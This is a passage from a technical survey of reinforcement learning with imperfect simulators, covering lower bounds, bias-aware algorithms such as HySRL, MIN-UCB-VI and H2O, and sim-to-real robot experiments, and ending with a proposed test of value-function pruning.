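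Exploratory policies can succeed well beyond this range. In the lock, they would reach the junction however large the mismatch there. Wagenmaker and colleagues ran a variant with a mismatch of 1/2, and the method still found the best policy quickly. They leave open whether any condition of this kind is necessary, and whether the gain extends from low-rank problems to bilinear classes. A general answer would probably need to consider where the simulator is wrong, since errors on the way to an informative state do more harm than errors at that state.

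### Using simulator resets

Wagenmaker and colleagues also ask whether a learner could do better if it could reset the simulator to any state. Research on resets has mostly assumed that the simulator is exact.

*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* introduces SimGolf, a version of GOLF that uses resets to estimate the Bellman operator's output directly, so F does not need to be complete. The result applies to any problem in which a single distribution of states and actions would cover all policies well, including low-rank problems. Like GOLF, SimGolf is computationally inefficient, and the paper's more efficient alternative requires stronger assumptions. With an imperfect simulator, SimGolf would converge on the simulator's optimal policy.

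Krishnamurthy and colleagues consider a learner that can also start from a given exploratory distribution of states at each step. In reality, the learner can't be placed in a state. As a rough substitute, it can run an exploratory policy that usually gets it there. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) uses resets to make exploration computationally efficient when the best policy has a simple linear form. Both papers study a single environment, so neither weakens the condition on ε_sim.

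*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* does use a simulator that can be reset but doesn't match the real environment. For each real record, the learner resets the simulator to the same state, takes the same action and computes the current value function's error on the simulated next state. It subtracts a multiple of this simulated error from the error on the real record, then adds back the simulator's average of the same term, reweighted to match the states and actions that the policy visits in the real environment. If the weights are correct, the two simulated terms cancel on average, so even a badly wrong simulator does not bias the estimate.

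This makes better use of the real data but doesn't add to it. Suppose a policy pushes hard half the time, but by chance seven of ten recorded pushes are hard. The simulator can help correct for the imbalance, but it can't reduce the noise in where the real puck lands. If the policy never pushes hard, the learner still finds out nothing about real hard pushes.

A simulator's value function can also guide real exploration. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning, which uses simulated values to add rewards during real exploration. On real robot manipulation tasks, it was at least twice as sample-efficient as methods that did not use simulation. But this guidance depends on the simulator's values, which in the lock slightly favour giving up. Exploratory policies avoid this problem because stage 1 does not use the task's reward.

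### The cost of exploring

Theorem 1 applies only to the final policy, not to the rewards lost during exploration, which may matter more than the number of episodes on a real system. Parikh and colleagues show that if the system has not changed and the untried actions are worse, every attempt to detect a change loses some reward. They therefore set a limit on the expected loss, which they calculate with the current simulator. The operator tries random actions on a sample of machines for a fixed period and leaves the rest on the current policy.

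They tested this on a simulated fleet of vending machines. When stocking mistakes cost little, no strategy beat the original simulator's policy by more than a few per cent. When mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at many machines, limited experiments earned the most in most scenarios. When demand had shifted at only a few machines, in ways not visible in the existing data, the best strategy was to keep refitting the simulator to ordinary operating data without trying other actions.

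## What must be known about the gap in advance

Exploratory policies can bring a learner to informative states, but the learner must still find out which action is best there. In *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, simulated data cannot reduce the number of real samples needed for this by more than a constant factor, even if the simulator is almost right. Algorithms that do save real samples need some information about the gap beforehand.

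### Why an almost correct simulator may not help

Consider problems with S states, A actions and transition probabilities that are the same at every step. The learner knows that the mismatch is at most α and wants a policy within ε of the best. Qu and colleagues prove that if α is at least 48ε/H², some simulator and real environment require on the order of

H³SA/ε²

real steps, or H²SA/ε² episodes. The best online methods need about the same number without a simulator.

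In the hard problems, each episode begins in a randomly chosen starting state. At every step the learner leaves that state with probability 1/H, whatever it does. It then enters either a good state, which pays 1 per step until the episode ends, or a bad state, which pays nothing. In the simulator, both are equally likely under every action. In reality, each starting state has one better action, which leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + γ when the learner leaves. The proof then runs as follows:

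1. The better action could be any of the A actions in each starting state, but the simulator is the same in every case. Unlimited simulated data therefore reveal nothing about which action is better.
2. The better action changes the transition probabilities by only γ/H, so each real record of it carries little information. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how much one record helps to tell two distributions apart, is about 2γ²/H.
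3. To do much better than guessing, the learner needs on the order of H/γ² real records of each action in each starting state, or HSA/γ² in total.
4. A policy that always picks a wrong action loses at least γ(H − 1)/6 per episode. With γ = 48ε/H, this is nearly 8ε, so the learner must find the better action in most starting states. Putting this γ into step 3 gives H³SA/ε², up to constants.

The rigorous version of step 3 starts with the better action's advantage removed. No rule can then pick that action with probability above 1/A on average. Restoring the advantage raises this probability by at most the total-variation distance between the distributions of the real data with and without the advantage. The divergence in step 2 bounds that distance.

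Take ten steps, five starting states, four actions and ε = 0.02. Then γ is 0.096 and the mismatch is below 0.01, but HSA/γ² is about 22,000 real steps. (The constant in the proof is small, so the theorem itself rules out success only with fewer than about 700.)

The proof also covers a learner that knows the exact size of the shift, since all the possible real environments are equally far from the simulator. The paper describes the result more narrowly, as one about learners without information on the shift. Knowing where the simulator is wrong would help more than knowing the shift's size, because only one action in each starting state differs from the simulator, and the learner's difficulty is finding it.

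The result becomes useful roughly where direct transfer stops being good enough. By the simulation lemma, a directly transferred policy is within ε of optimal if the mismatch is at most ε/(2H²), which is 1/96 of the mismatch in the theorem.

### HySRL: finding where the simulator is wrong

The algorithm in the same paper, HySRL, assumes that the simulator is never just slightly wrong. The learner knows two numbers:

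- β, such that the real and simulated transitions at each state–action pair are either identical or at least β apart in total variation. Qu and colleagues call this a β-separable shift.
- σ, such that for every pair, some policy reaches it in the real environment with probability at least σ at some step.

The puck problem is separable with β = 0.3, because the simulator is wrong about hard first pushes by 0.3 and right about everything else. HySRL then has three stages:

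1. Explore the real environment without regard to reward. The learner scores each pair by how uncertain its transitions still are, and follows the policy that leads to the most uncertainty. It stops once its estimates are within β/4 of the real probabilities at every pair.
2. Compare these estimates with the simulated data, which must also be accurate to β/4. Mark a pair as shifted if the two differ by more than β/2. The errors add up to at most β/2, so the learner does not mark a pair where the simulator is right, and it catches those where the simulator is wrong.
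3. Explore optimistically for the actual reward. Use only real records for the shifted pairs and only simulated records for the rest.

If B is the set of shifted pairs, the number of real steps is, up to logarithmic factors, the smaller of

H³SA/ε² and H³|B|/ε² + H²S²A/(σβ)².

The last term is the number of samples stage 1 needs, which does not depend on ε. If β is so small that stage 1 would need more samples than learning from scratch, HySRL does not use the simulator data. This happens in the numerical example above, where β would be below 0.01. The simulator data must also contain on the order of H³/ε² + S/β² records of each state-action pair.

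Suppose a grid has 16 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, and the simulator is wrong about 12 of the 64 state-action pairs. With β = 0.45 and σ = 0.1, stage 1 saves more real steps than it uses only if ε is below about 0.045, where the maximum return is 20. At ε = 0.01, HySRL needs less than a quarter of the real steps that online learning needs, ignoring constants.

The bound is consistent with Jiang's example of the missing gate, in which the learner had to try every obstacle, because HySRL also tries every pair, though only enough to detect an error of size β. Like Jiang's repair method, HySRL saves little or nothing when a simulator is slightly wrong everywhere. If several simulators are available, the bound's main term counts only the pairs that all of them get wrong.

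Qu and colleagues tested HySRL on a grid of this size. The real version had three absorbing states, which trap the learner, and the simulated version, which supplied 100,000 episodes of data, had none. Averaged over five runs, HySRL found the optimal policy with fewer real samples than BPI-UCBVI, a leading online method. In another test, they set β to 0.45 when its true value was between 0.05 and 0.4. The final policy was only slightly worse and still better than BPI-UCBVI's. At that setting, stage 2 misses shifts below about 0.225, but shifts that small may do little damage. The grid suits HySRL because the simulator's errors are large and confined to a few states. The comparison also does not include direct transfer.

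### A two-armed example

Another approach is to tell the learner how wrong the data might be. Cheung and Lyu do this for bandits in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, where they first prove that the learner needs such information.

Suppose a learner chooses between two arms for 10,000 rounds, and rewards have a standard deviation of 1. In unlimited offline data, the mean reward is 0 for arm 1 and −0.1 for arm 2. In one version of the problem, the real means match the data. In the other, arm 2's real mean is 0.1, so it is the better arm.

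When the data are right, a learner that trusts them might pull arm 2 only ten times on average, for an expected total loss of 1. UCB, which ignores the offline data, would lose on the order of log(10,000)/0.1, or about 90. But ten pulls are too few to reliably tell an average of −0.1 from 0.1. If arm 2 is better, the trusting learner therefore has at least a 68% chance of pulling arm 1 in half the rounds or more, so its expected loss is at least 340. Cheung and Lyu prove more generally that if a learner improves on UCB by a power of the number of rounds when the data are right, it does much worse than UCB on some other problem with the same offline data.

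The proof no longer applies if the learner knows a limit V on the difference between each arm's offline and real averages. With V = 0.05, arm 2 pays at most −0.05, so the second version is impossible. Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB, calculates two upper limits on each arm's real average:

- the usual UCB limit, from real pulls only
- the average of all m offline and N real records, plus a sampling allowance, plus V · m/(N + m) for possible bias.

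The learner takes the smaller of the two limits for each arm and pulls the arm where that value is highest. With unlimited offline data, the second limit for arm 2 is −0.1 + V. If V is 0.05, the learner stops pulling arm 2 after trying it once. If V is 0.3, the second limit is 0.2, and the learner has to rely mainly on real pulls.

For an arm that pays Δ less than the best one, m offline records reduce the bound on regret by

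m · Δ · max{1 − ω/Δ, 0}², where ω = V + (offline average − real average).

When arm 2's data are accurate and V = 0.05, each offline record saves 0.025, a quarter of what it would save with V = 0. If V is 0.1 or more, the saving is zero. The direction of the bias also matters. If arm 2's true mean reward is −0.1 but its offline average is −0.15, then ω is zero and the saving is as large as with exact data, because the data make a bad arm look worse. A nearly matching lower bound contains almost the same saving term, so other methods cannot do much better with the same information.

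In simulations with four arms, MIN-UCB did well when V was small and matched UCB when V was large. A variant that always used the second limit did badly when V was large. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) tests a related method, LUCB-H, for learners that only have to name the best arm.

### Bias bounds for each state and action

Wu and colleagues extend MIN-UCB to decision processes with finitely many states. They object to both of HySRL's assumptions because reaching every shifted pair may be impossible or unsafe, and real discrepancies often vary continuously. Their method instead requires, for each pair, a bound ν(s, a) on twice the total-variation distance between the real and simulated transitions. In the puck problem, ν is 0.6 for a hard first push and 0 for everything else.

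The algorithm, MIN-UCB-VI, works backwards from the last step and calculates two optimistic values for each state-action pair. One uses only real records, while the other pools real and simulated records and adds H · ν(s, a) multiplied by the simulated share of the records. The learner keeps the smaller value and acts greedily.

With plentiful simulated data, the value of a soft first push is close to 0.7 from the start, so the learner does not need to explore it. The pooled value of a hard push is 0.65 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.85, which is too high to be informative, so the learner relies on the estimate from real records. It keeps pushing hard and finds that this is better. Hy-Q failed on the same data because it pooled the records without allowing for bias.

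Over K episodes, the regret is at most of order

H · min{ √(SAK), K · H²ν_max + K√(H/τ) },

if ν_max, the largest bound, is small. Here τ is roughly the number of records of every pair that the learner could have if it used its real steps to fill gaps in the simulated data. Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form with Hν_max in place of H²ν_max.

The lower bound shows that a single limit for all pairs achieves little. Even with unlimited simulated data, the bias term leaves an average loss of order H²ν_max per episode. Since ν_max is 2ε_sim, this equals 2H²ε_sim, the most that direct transfer can lose under the simulation lemma. Ignoring constants, the simulated data therefore improve the worst-case guarantee only at accuracies that direct transfer already reaches without real data.

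A second algorithm, MAX-LCB-VI, chooses a final policy after exploration. It calculates two pessimistic values for each pair and keeps the larger one. The shortfall of the resulting policy is at most of order

H · min{ √(SA/K), Hν_max + √( S / (N_sim/C + K/A) ) },

where N_sim is the number of simulated episodes. C is the largest factor by which the optimal policy visits a pair in reality more often than the simulated data do. This resembles the formula of Huang and colleagues for offline data without bias, with an added error of H²ν_max that more simulation cannot remove.

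Both algorithms can save more episodes if the best action is clearly better than the others. If every sub-optimal action is worse than the best one by at least Δ_min, simulated data reduce the number of episodes that MAX-LCB-VI needs, provided that H²ν_max is below Δ_min. But under that condition, the simulator's best policy is already optimal in reality. Real and simulated optimal values differ by at most H²ε_sim, so the simulator can reverse the order of two actions only if their real values are within 2H²ε_sim, or H²ν_max, of each other. The result is therefore more useful for a limited set of old records than for a simulator that can run indefinitely.

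Separate bounds for each state-action pair are more promising. MIN-UCB-VI can reduce the number of real episodes needed wherever ν(s, a) is small, even if the simulator is badly wrong elsewhere and direct transfer fails. The reduction has the same form as in the bandit case, but the proof requires ν(s, a) to be below about Δ/H³, where Δ is the value lost by taking the action instead of the best one and H is the number of steps per episode. With 20 steps, the threshold is about Δ/8,000.

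Wu and colleagues ran experiments on a grid of the same size as Qu and colleagues', but changed the success rate of moves across the whole grid. Moves succeeded 95% of the time in the real version and 75%, 45% or 25% of the time in the simulated one. MIN-UCB-VI had lower regret than online learning in all three cases, while a version that always used the pooled estimate could do worse when the bias was large. MAX-LCB-VI also beat its online counterpart. The theory does not explain these gains, because with 20 steps no action can lose more than 20 in value, so the saving term is zero unless ν is below about 0.0025, far smaller than any bias they tested. They also scaled the exploration bonuses by 0.01, which may account for part of the difference.

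If the bounds are unknown, the learner can run versions of MIN-UCB-VI with different guesses and gradually favour those that collect more reward. When the bias is large, this approach has a regret bound worse than that of online learning by a factor of H√(SA), or 160 on this grid. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid this extra factor. Cheung and Lyu's bandit example limits what any method can achieve, because a bandit is a one-step decision process.

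### Bounds on model parameters

A table of bounds is impractical if there are too many states to list. In *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, Zhang and Sinclair (2026) assume that the transition probabilities are a weighted combination of known functions with d unknown weights. The learner is given a limit on the distance between the real and offline weight vectors.

Their algorithm maintains two sets of plausible weights. One comes from real data alone, and the other from both sources, with a wider margin to allow for the shift. The learner plans optimistically using only weights that belong to both sets. This resembles pruning value functions with a simulator, but the algorithm discards models of the environment instead. As long as the limit on the shift is valid, the guarantee is never worse than for online learning.

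If the offline data cover all d directions well, they improve the rate when the limit on the shift is well below 1/√K and there are many more offline than online episodes. A simulator with a fixed error therefore helps less as the learner seeks greater accuracy. Zhang and Sinclair also show that covering a good policy is no longer enough, because the best policies in the two environments may differ greatly.

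### Why exploratory policies are still useful

Wagenmaker and colleagues use a simulator to reduce the number of real episodes needed from exponential to polynomial, even though their learner is not given ε_sim. Qu and colleagues find that shifted data do not help, but the two results do not necessarily conflict, because Wagenmaker and colleagues compare with naive exploration and direct transfer, while Qu and colleagues compare with the best online methods.

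The two papers also use different kinds of hard problem. In Qu and colleagues' construction, the learner's actions don't affect how long it stays in a starting state, so exploratory policies cannot improve on random actions. The only difficulty is telling the actions apart. In the combination lock, the main difficulty is reaching the junction, and a simulator can help the learner get there even if it is wrong about what happens at the junction.

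The lower bound also applies to pruning value functions. As in the lock, a radius that is safe for one possible real environment is safe for all of them, so pruning with that radius cannot distinguish between them.

Wagenmaker and colleagues' guarantee also relies on knowing in advance that ε_sim is below a cap, which the learner can't easily check. If the cap is 0.00005, as in the earlier two-feature example, detecting an error of that size at a single pair can take about 400 million real records.

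| Work | What the learner is told about the gap | What else the guarantee assumes | Benefit of simulated or offline data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, lower bound | At most an upper limit α ≥ 48ε/H² | Finite states | None in the worst case, beyond a constant factor |
| Qu and colleagues, HySRL | Smallest possible non-zero shift, β | Every pair is reachable, with known σ | Fewer real samples if few pairs are shifted |
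| Cheung and Lyu | Limit V for each arm | A single repeated choice | Fewer pulls of clearly worse arms |
| Wu and colleagues | Limit ν for each pair | Finite states | Fewer real episodes where ν is small |
| Wu and colleagues, unknown bias | Nothing | Finite states | Possible gain, but a worse guarantee if the bias is large |
| Zhang and Sinclair | Limit on the distance between weights | Linear mixture with known features | Lower regret if the shift is small and coverage good |
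| Wagenmaker and colleagues | Nothing | ε_sim is below a cap; low-rank transitions; completeness | Polynomial instead of exponential, compared with naive methods |

A separate bound for each state-action pair could make pruning more precise. In the puck problem, the total-variation limit for the whole simulator gives a radius of about 0.11. If half the simulated first pushes are soft, pruning with this radius keeps candidates that value a soft push at up to 1.17, even though the simulator's value of 0.7 is correct. With a tight bound for soft pushes, the learner could discard those overestimates and still allow the value of a hard push to vary.

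But wrong information can be worse than none. If MIN-UCB-VI receives a bound of zero for hard pushes, its pooled estimate stays near 0.65. The learner then chooses soft pushes and may never collect the real data that would reveal the error. Wagenmaker and colleagues' method is safer. If ε_sim exceeds the cap, the guarantee no longer holds, but the learner still compares its final policy with the simulator's best policy by testing both in the real environment. With enough test episodes, it is unlikely to return a policy much worse than direct transfer would.

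## Experiments that combine simulated and real data

Wagenmaker and colleagues ran four experiments, all testing exploratory policies rather than the discarding of value functions, which the paper develops only in theory. Other researchers have trained on simulated and real data together or reused simulator-trained value functions on real robots, and their results are indirectly relevant to discarding value functions.

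### Exploratory policies on four tasks

The first experiment uses the combination lock with a mismatch of 1/2, which exploratory policies solve quickly. A learner that holds out stays in s₁ after the junction with probability 1/4 in the simulator and 3/4 in reality, so giving up is best in the simulator and holding out is best in reality. The paper describes the rewards in two incompatible ways, but this ordering holds under both. Direct transfer and naive exploration failed throughout the run. Averaged over 20 trials, the number of real samples needed grew with the number of states and the horizon, but hardly with the number of useless actions.

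Only this experiment runs the algorithm that the theory analyses. The other three use soft actor-critic (SAC), a deep learning method that trains a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates the policy's Q-function. To make the exploratory policies differ, a classifier is trained to identify the running policy from the state, and each policy receives a bonus for being easy to identify. The policies also receive some of the task's reward, which the theory does not include.

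The second experiment uses a simulator of Tycho, a robot arm that holds chopsticks and has to touch a small hanging ball. A second copy of the simulator, with twice the control frequency and different action limits, stands in for reality. The learner starts from scratch in this copy and gets a reward only when it touches the ball. Wagenmaker and colleagues repeated the simulator training four times and ran two trials per training run. The directly transferred policy never touched the ball, so SAC had no reward to learn from. The exploratory policies touched it occasionally, which was enough for SAC to learn the task.

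Training without any simulator made slow progress on this task, and direct transfer did worse. Exploratory policies trained only to differ from one another did much worse than those also trained on the task. Wagenmaker and colleagues also selected the policies that obtained reward in the second simulator and stored exploratory data only from episodes with reward, so part of the gain comes from this selection.

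In the third experiment, a simulated Franka arm hammers a nail into a board. The simulation standing in for the real environment uses nail positions and stiffnesses well outside the training range. Both methods start from the simulator's best policy and fine-tune it with SAC, but direct transfer collects data with that policy, while the other method collects it with ten exploratory policies. Direct transfer does learn this time, but more slowly than the exploratory method and to a much lower success rate.

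In the last experiment, a real Franka arm has to push a 75 mm wide puck from the centre of a surface to its edge. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained fifteen exploratory policies for 20 million simulated steps, which took about three hours, and then fine-tuned on the robot for about 90 minutes. The learner with exploratory policies solved the task in all 6 runs, while direct transfer with fine-tuning solved it in none of its 6. If the two methods were equally good, a split this extreme in either direction would occur about once in 460 experiments. However, the paper mentions only one round of simulator training for the puck, so the six runs may share the same fifteen policies.

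Training on the real puck also uses simulated records. SAC starts with only simulated records, and their share falls steadily to zero over 3,000 steps, or about six minutes of robot motion. This method pools simulated and real data, as Hy-Q does, with a schedule that eventually removes the simulator's bias, and it never rules out any candidate value function.

### H2O: fixed real data, exploration in the simulator

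*When to Trust Your Simulator* (Niu, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses "hybrid" for the reverse arrangement, in which the learner has a fixed set of real records and explores only in an imperfect simulator. Its method, H2O, corrects for the simulator's errors in two ways.

The first correction reweights simulated records by P_real(s′ | s, a) / P_sim(s′ | s, a). To estimate this ratio, H2O trains two classifiers to distinguish real records from simulated ones. One takes the state, action and next state as input, and the other takes only the state and action. Dividing the first classifier's odds that a record is real by the second's gives the ratio.

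For the puck's hard first push, the simulator reaches the near state with probability 0.3, while the real probability is 0.6. Simulated records that end near the goal therefore get a weight of 2, and those that end far from it get 0.57. The weighted average of the labels is 0.3 × 2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.57 × 0.5 = 0.8, the correct value. But the classifiers can learn these weights only if the real dataset contains hard pushes, and H2O can't collect more real ones.

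The second correction lowers the values of simulated state–action pairs where the dynamics seem to differ, and raises the values of pairs in the real data. In a simplified version of the update that Niu and colleagues analyse, the value of each pair changes by

−β · (ω − d_real) / (d_real + d_sim).

Here β sets the strength of the correction, ω is the pair's share of the total estimated mismatch, and d_real and d_sim are the pair's shares of the real and simulated data.

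This correction does not depend on the direction of the simulator's error. Among first pushes, only the hard push has any mismatch, so its ω is 1 and the soft push's is 0. If both datasets contain the two pushes equally often, their values become 0.8 − β/2 and 0.7 + β/2. With β above 0.1, the learner chooses the soft push, even though the reweighting had already given the right answer.

Niu and colleagues tested H2O on HalfCheetah, a standard simulated running task. They treated the unmodified task as the real environment, and the learner explored versions with double gravity, less friction or noisy joints. They paired each of three real datasets with each of the three altered simulators, and H2O had the highest average return in six of the nine cases. DARC did best in the other three, all of which used a dataset that included expert play. DARC trains in the simulator and subtracts reward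 where the simulator's dynamics seem to differ from the real ones.

Removing parts of H2O shows which correction matters. These are average returns for one dataset and the double-gravity simulator.

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| H2O | 6,813 |
| H2O with the same penalty on all simulated pairs | 6,675 |
| H2O without the penalty | 6,501 |
| H2O without reweighting | 4,721 |
| H2O without either | 5,290 |
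| Real data only (CQL) | 5,774 |
| Simulator only (SAC) | 4,513 |

Reweighting accounts for most of the gain. Without it, adding simulated records gave worse results than using the real data alone, as expected, because pooling the two introduces bias.

Niu and colleagues recorded 100,000 steps of human control on a real robot that balances on two wheeled legs. H2O kept the robot standing, while CQL, trained only on the real recordings, lost control after about 12 seconds. The policies trained mainly in the simulator failed almost immediately.

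*H2O+* (Niu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) drops the penalty and keeps the reweighting. It also learns a separate value function from the real data alone and mixes it into every regression label, with a weight λ of 0.1. Across the altered simulators, average returns rose from 6,573 to 6,947 on one HalfCheetah dataset and from 2,738 to 3,596 on Walker2d, a walking task. The mixing made little difference. With double gravity, the return was 6,738 at λ = 0 and 6,861 at λ = 0.1, a gap well within the variation between runs. Without reweighting, the return fell to 5,579.

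H2O+ also kept a wheeled robot balanced after training with only 16,588 real steps. The original H2O fell within three seconds on this robot, so its earlier success may have depended on the larger dataset.

### Limiting exploration in the simulator

A simulated episode that starts from the usual start state can drift further from reality with every step. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *State Revisit and Re-explore*, therefore restart some simulated episodes from states in the real dataset. Their method, SR2, picks a recorded state at random, and a small learned policy decides whether to restart there. Training is otherwise the same as in H2O. SR2 needs a simulator that can be reset to any recorded state, and Wagenmaker and colleagues do not assume one.

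The paper's overall averages cover different altered simulators for different methods, so the averages below include only the altered simulators on which every method in the row has a result. The SR2 results use a million simulated steps.

| Task and real dataset | H2O | H2O+ | SR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium replay | 6,495 | 6,836 | 7,049 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 6,850 | 7,006 | 7,314 |
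| HalfCheetah, medium expert | 5,428 | – | 5,422 |
| Walker2d, medium replay | 2,801 | 3,468 | 4,264 |

SR2 has a clear advantage on Walker2d. On the dataset with expert play, it has no advantage until it gets three times as many simulated steps. Most of the gain comes from restarting itself. In one test, random restarts raised the return from 5,928 to 7,098, and the learned policy added another 217.

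All these experiments use a fixed real dataset. They can show how to use simulated records without taking on the simulator's bias, but they can't show whether a simulator reduces the number of real episodes a learner has to collect.

### Soft preferences and hard constraints

H2O's penalty shifts values without ruling any out. A learner could also treat the simulator's own values as a soft preference, which would be better than pruning in some ways and worse in others.

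In the earlier example, a single push succeeds with probability 0.80 in the simulator and 0.75 in reality. A constraint with a radius of 0.025 allows any value from 0.642 to 0.958. A soft preference might count the simulator's estimate as 20 extra pushes with an average of 0.80. After 20 real pushes that average 0.75, the constraint leaves the estimate at 0.75, while the preference moves it to 0.775. After 1,000 real pushes with the same average, the preference moves the estimate only to 0.751.

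If the simulator is much worse than expected and the real success rate is 0.40, the constrained estimate stays at 0.642 no matter how much real data is collected, while the soft preference gives 0.408 after 1,000 pushes. A soft preference introduces some bias even when the simulator is good, but real data can outweigh it. A constraint avoids this bias when the radius is right and the real fit lies inside it, but real data cannot correct a radius that is too small.

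### Reusing simulator-trained values on real robots

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, give the details of the method mentioned earlier, which turns the simulator's value function, V_sim, into extra rewards. Ignoring discounting, the reward for moving from s to s′ becomes

r + V_sim(s′) − V_sim(s).

Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except at the start and end, so they guide exploration without changing which policy is best. Yin and colleagues also make the learner plan only k steps ahead. When the terms cancel over those k steps, V_sim at the last state reached remains and stands in for all later rewards. The learner therefore uses real data to work out how to reach that state and relies on the simulator for its value.

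This works well for the puck because the simulator gives the correct values for near and far. With k = 1, real records of both pushes give values of 0.8 and 0.7, so the learner pushes hard.

This method fails on the combination lock from the lower bounds, where giving up has a higher value in the simulator than holding out. A learner that plans one step ahead gives up immediately, however much real data it has. It would have to plan past the junction, H − 1 steps ahead from the start, to find that holding out is better. With a short lookahead, V_sim acts as a hard constraint with zero tolerance.

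Yin and colleagues' guarantee assumes that every state has a real action for which the expected sum of the reward and the next state's simulated value is at least the current state's simulated value. This can hold even when the real dynamics differ greatly from the simulated ones, as long as the robot can still make the same movements by other means. The lock also meets the condition, because giving up achieves exactly the simulated value. The condition ensures that the learner does about as well as the simulator predicts, but not that it finds something better.

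In tests on five real tasks with a Franka arm, the method reached 100% success at hammering and pushing within an hour, and 70% at inserting a table leg within two hours. Two of the pushing tasks used a towel and a soft ball, which the simulator modelled as a rigid puck. Adding the rewards without shortening the lookahead worked less well, but that version also lacked a learned model of the real dynamics. In separate tests between simulators, the length of the lookahead mattered a great deal for putting a peg in a hole but hardly at all for walking.

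*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek et al., 2026) freezes even more of what the robot learned in simulation, including the networks that interpret its sensors, predict rewards and estimate values. Real data updates only the network that predicts the results of the robot's actions, and the robot plans using all of these networks. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, it improved at two manipulation tasks and two walking tasks, on which other fine-tuning methods made little progress or got worse. Levy and colleagues argue that the frozen values need only rank states correctly. This method is the closest deep learning counterpart to pruning, since the robot uses real data only to choose among behaviours that the frozen values favour. But its designers decide in advance which parts to freeze, whereas pruning tests each candidate against simulated data and allows for some error.

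Other results suggest that keeping a simulator's values can be harmful. *SLowRL* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for legged robots, found that updating the policy while leaving the critic unchanged significantly reduced performance. The old critic gave misleading estimates of which actions were better than average.

*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a race car. It describes a downward spiral in which the critic overestimates some actions under the real dynamics, the policy adopts those actions, and the robot reaches states where the critic is even less accurate. Its remedy is to update the policy less often and in smaller steps, so that the critic can adapt first, and to keep earlier records in the training data.

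Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what the transferred networks estimate. As and colleagues transfer a Q-function critic, which includes the simulator's prediction of what an action will do. For the puck's hard push, that gives 0.65, which is wrong. Yin and colleagues transfer state values and learn the effects of actions from real data, which gives 0.8. State values can also be wrong, because they depend on all later transitions. Transferring them therefore helps most when the simulator is wrong about how to reach good states but right about which states are good.

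*SimLauncher* (2025) transfers a policy from the simulator instead of values. It uses this policy to explore and to generate demonstrations, which help train the critic.

### Isolating the effect of a smaller candidate set

None of these experiments measures what a smaller candidate set contributes by itself, because each comparison changes something else as well.

| Experiments | What comes from the simulator | What the main comparison changes |
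|---|---|---|
| Wagenmaker and colleagues | Exploratory policies | Which real data the learner collects |
| H2O, H2O+ and SR2 | Simulated records | How the learner weights or generates those records |
| Yin and colleagues | Frozen state values | Values, lookahead and real data together |
| Levy and colleagues | Frozen sensor, reward and value networks | The whole method of adaptation |
| As and colleagues | Policy, critic and old records | How training proceeds |

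In the closest experiment, Yin and colleagues run the same planning method with and without the frozen simulator values. But each learner collects its own real data, so better values also improve its exploration.

To test the constraint from problem B.1 directly, researchers could run exploratory policies in the real environment once and store the records. They would then run the backward regressions on those records twice, with and without the constraint, keeping the function class and settings the same. They would need the real environment again only to test the two resulting policies. Repeating the regressions and tests with random subsets of the records would show how the constraint's effect depends on the amount of real data.

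The subsets would have to include very small ones. In the push example, the constraint reduces the mean squared error with 20 real pushes by about as much as seven extra pushes would, but it has almost no effect with 200.

With neural networks, a third version should start from the weights learned in simulation but omit the constraint, since a good starting point alone could produce the same improvement. A fourth could replace the constraint with a soft preference of similar strength.

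The test should begin with two simulators and a finite class, where researchers can check whether each radius keeps the correct function and count how many functions remain. They could then add functions to F that the simulator rules out, which would leave the restricted set unchanged. Some of these functions should take many real episodes to reject. If Theorem 3 describes a real saving, the unconstrained learner should need more real data as F grows, while the constrained learner should not.
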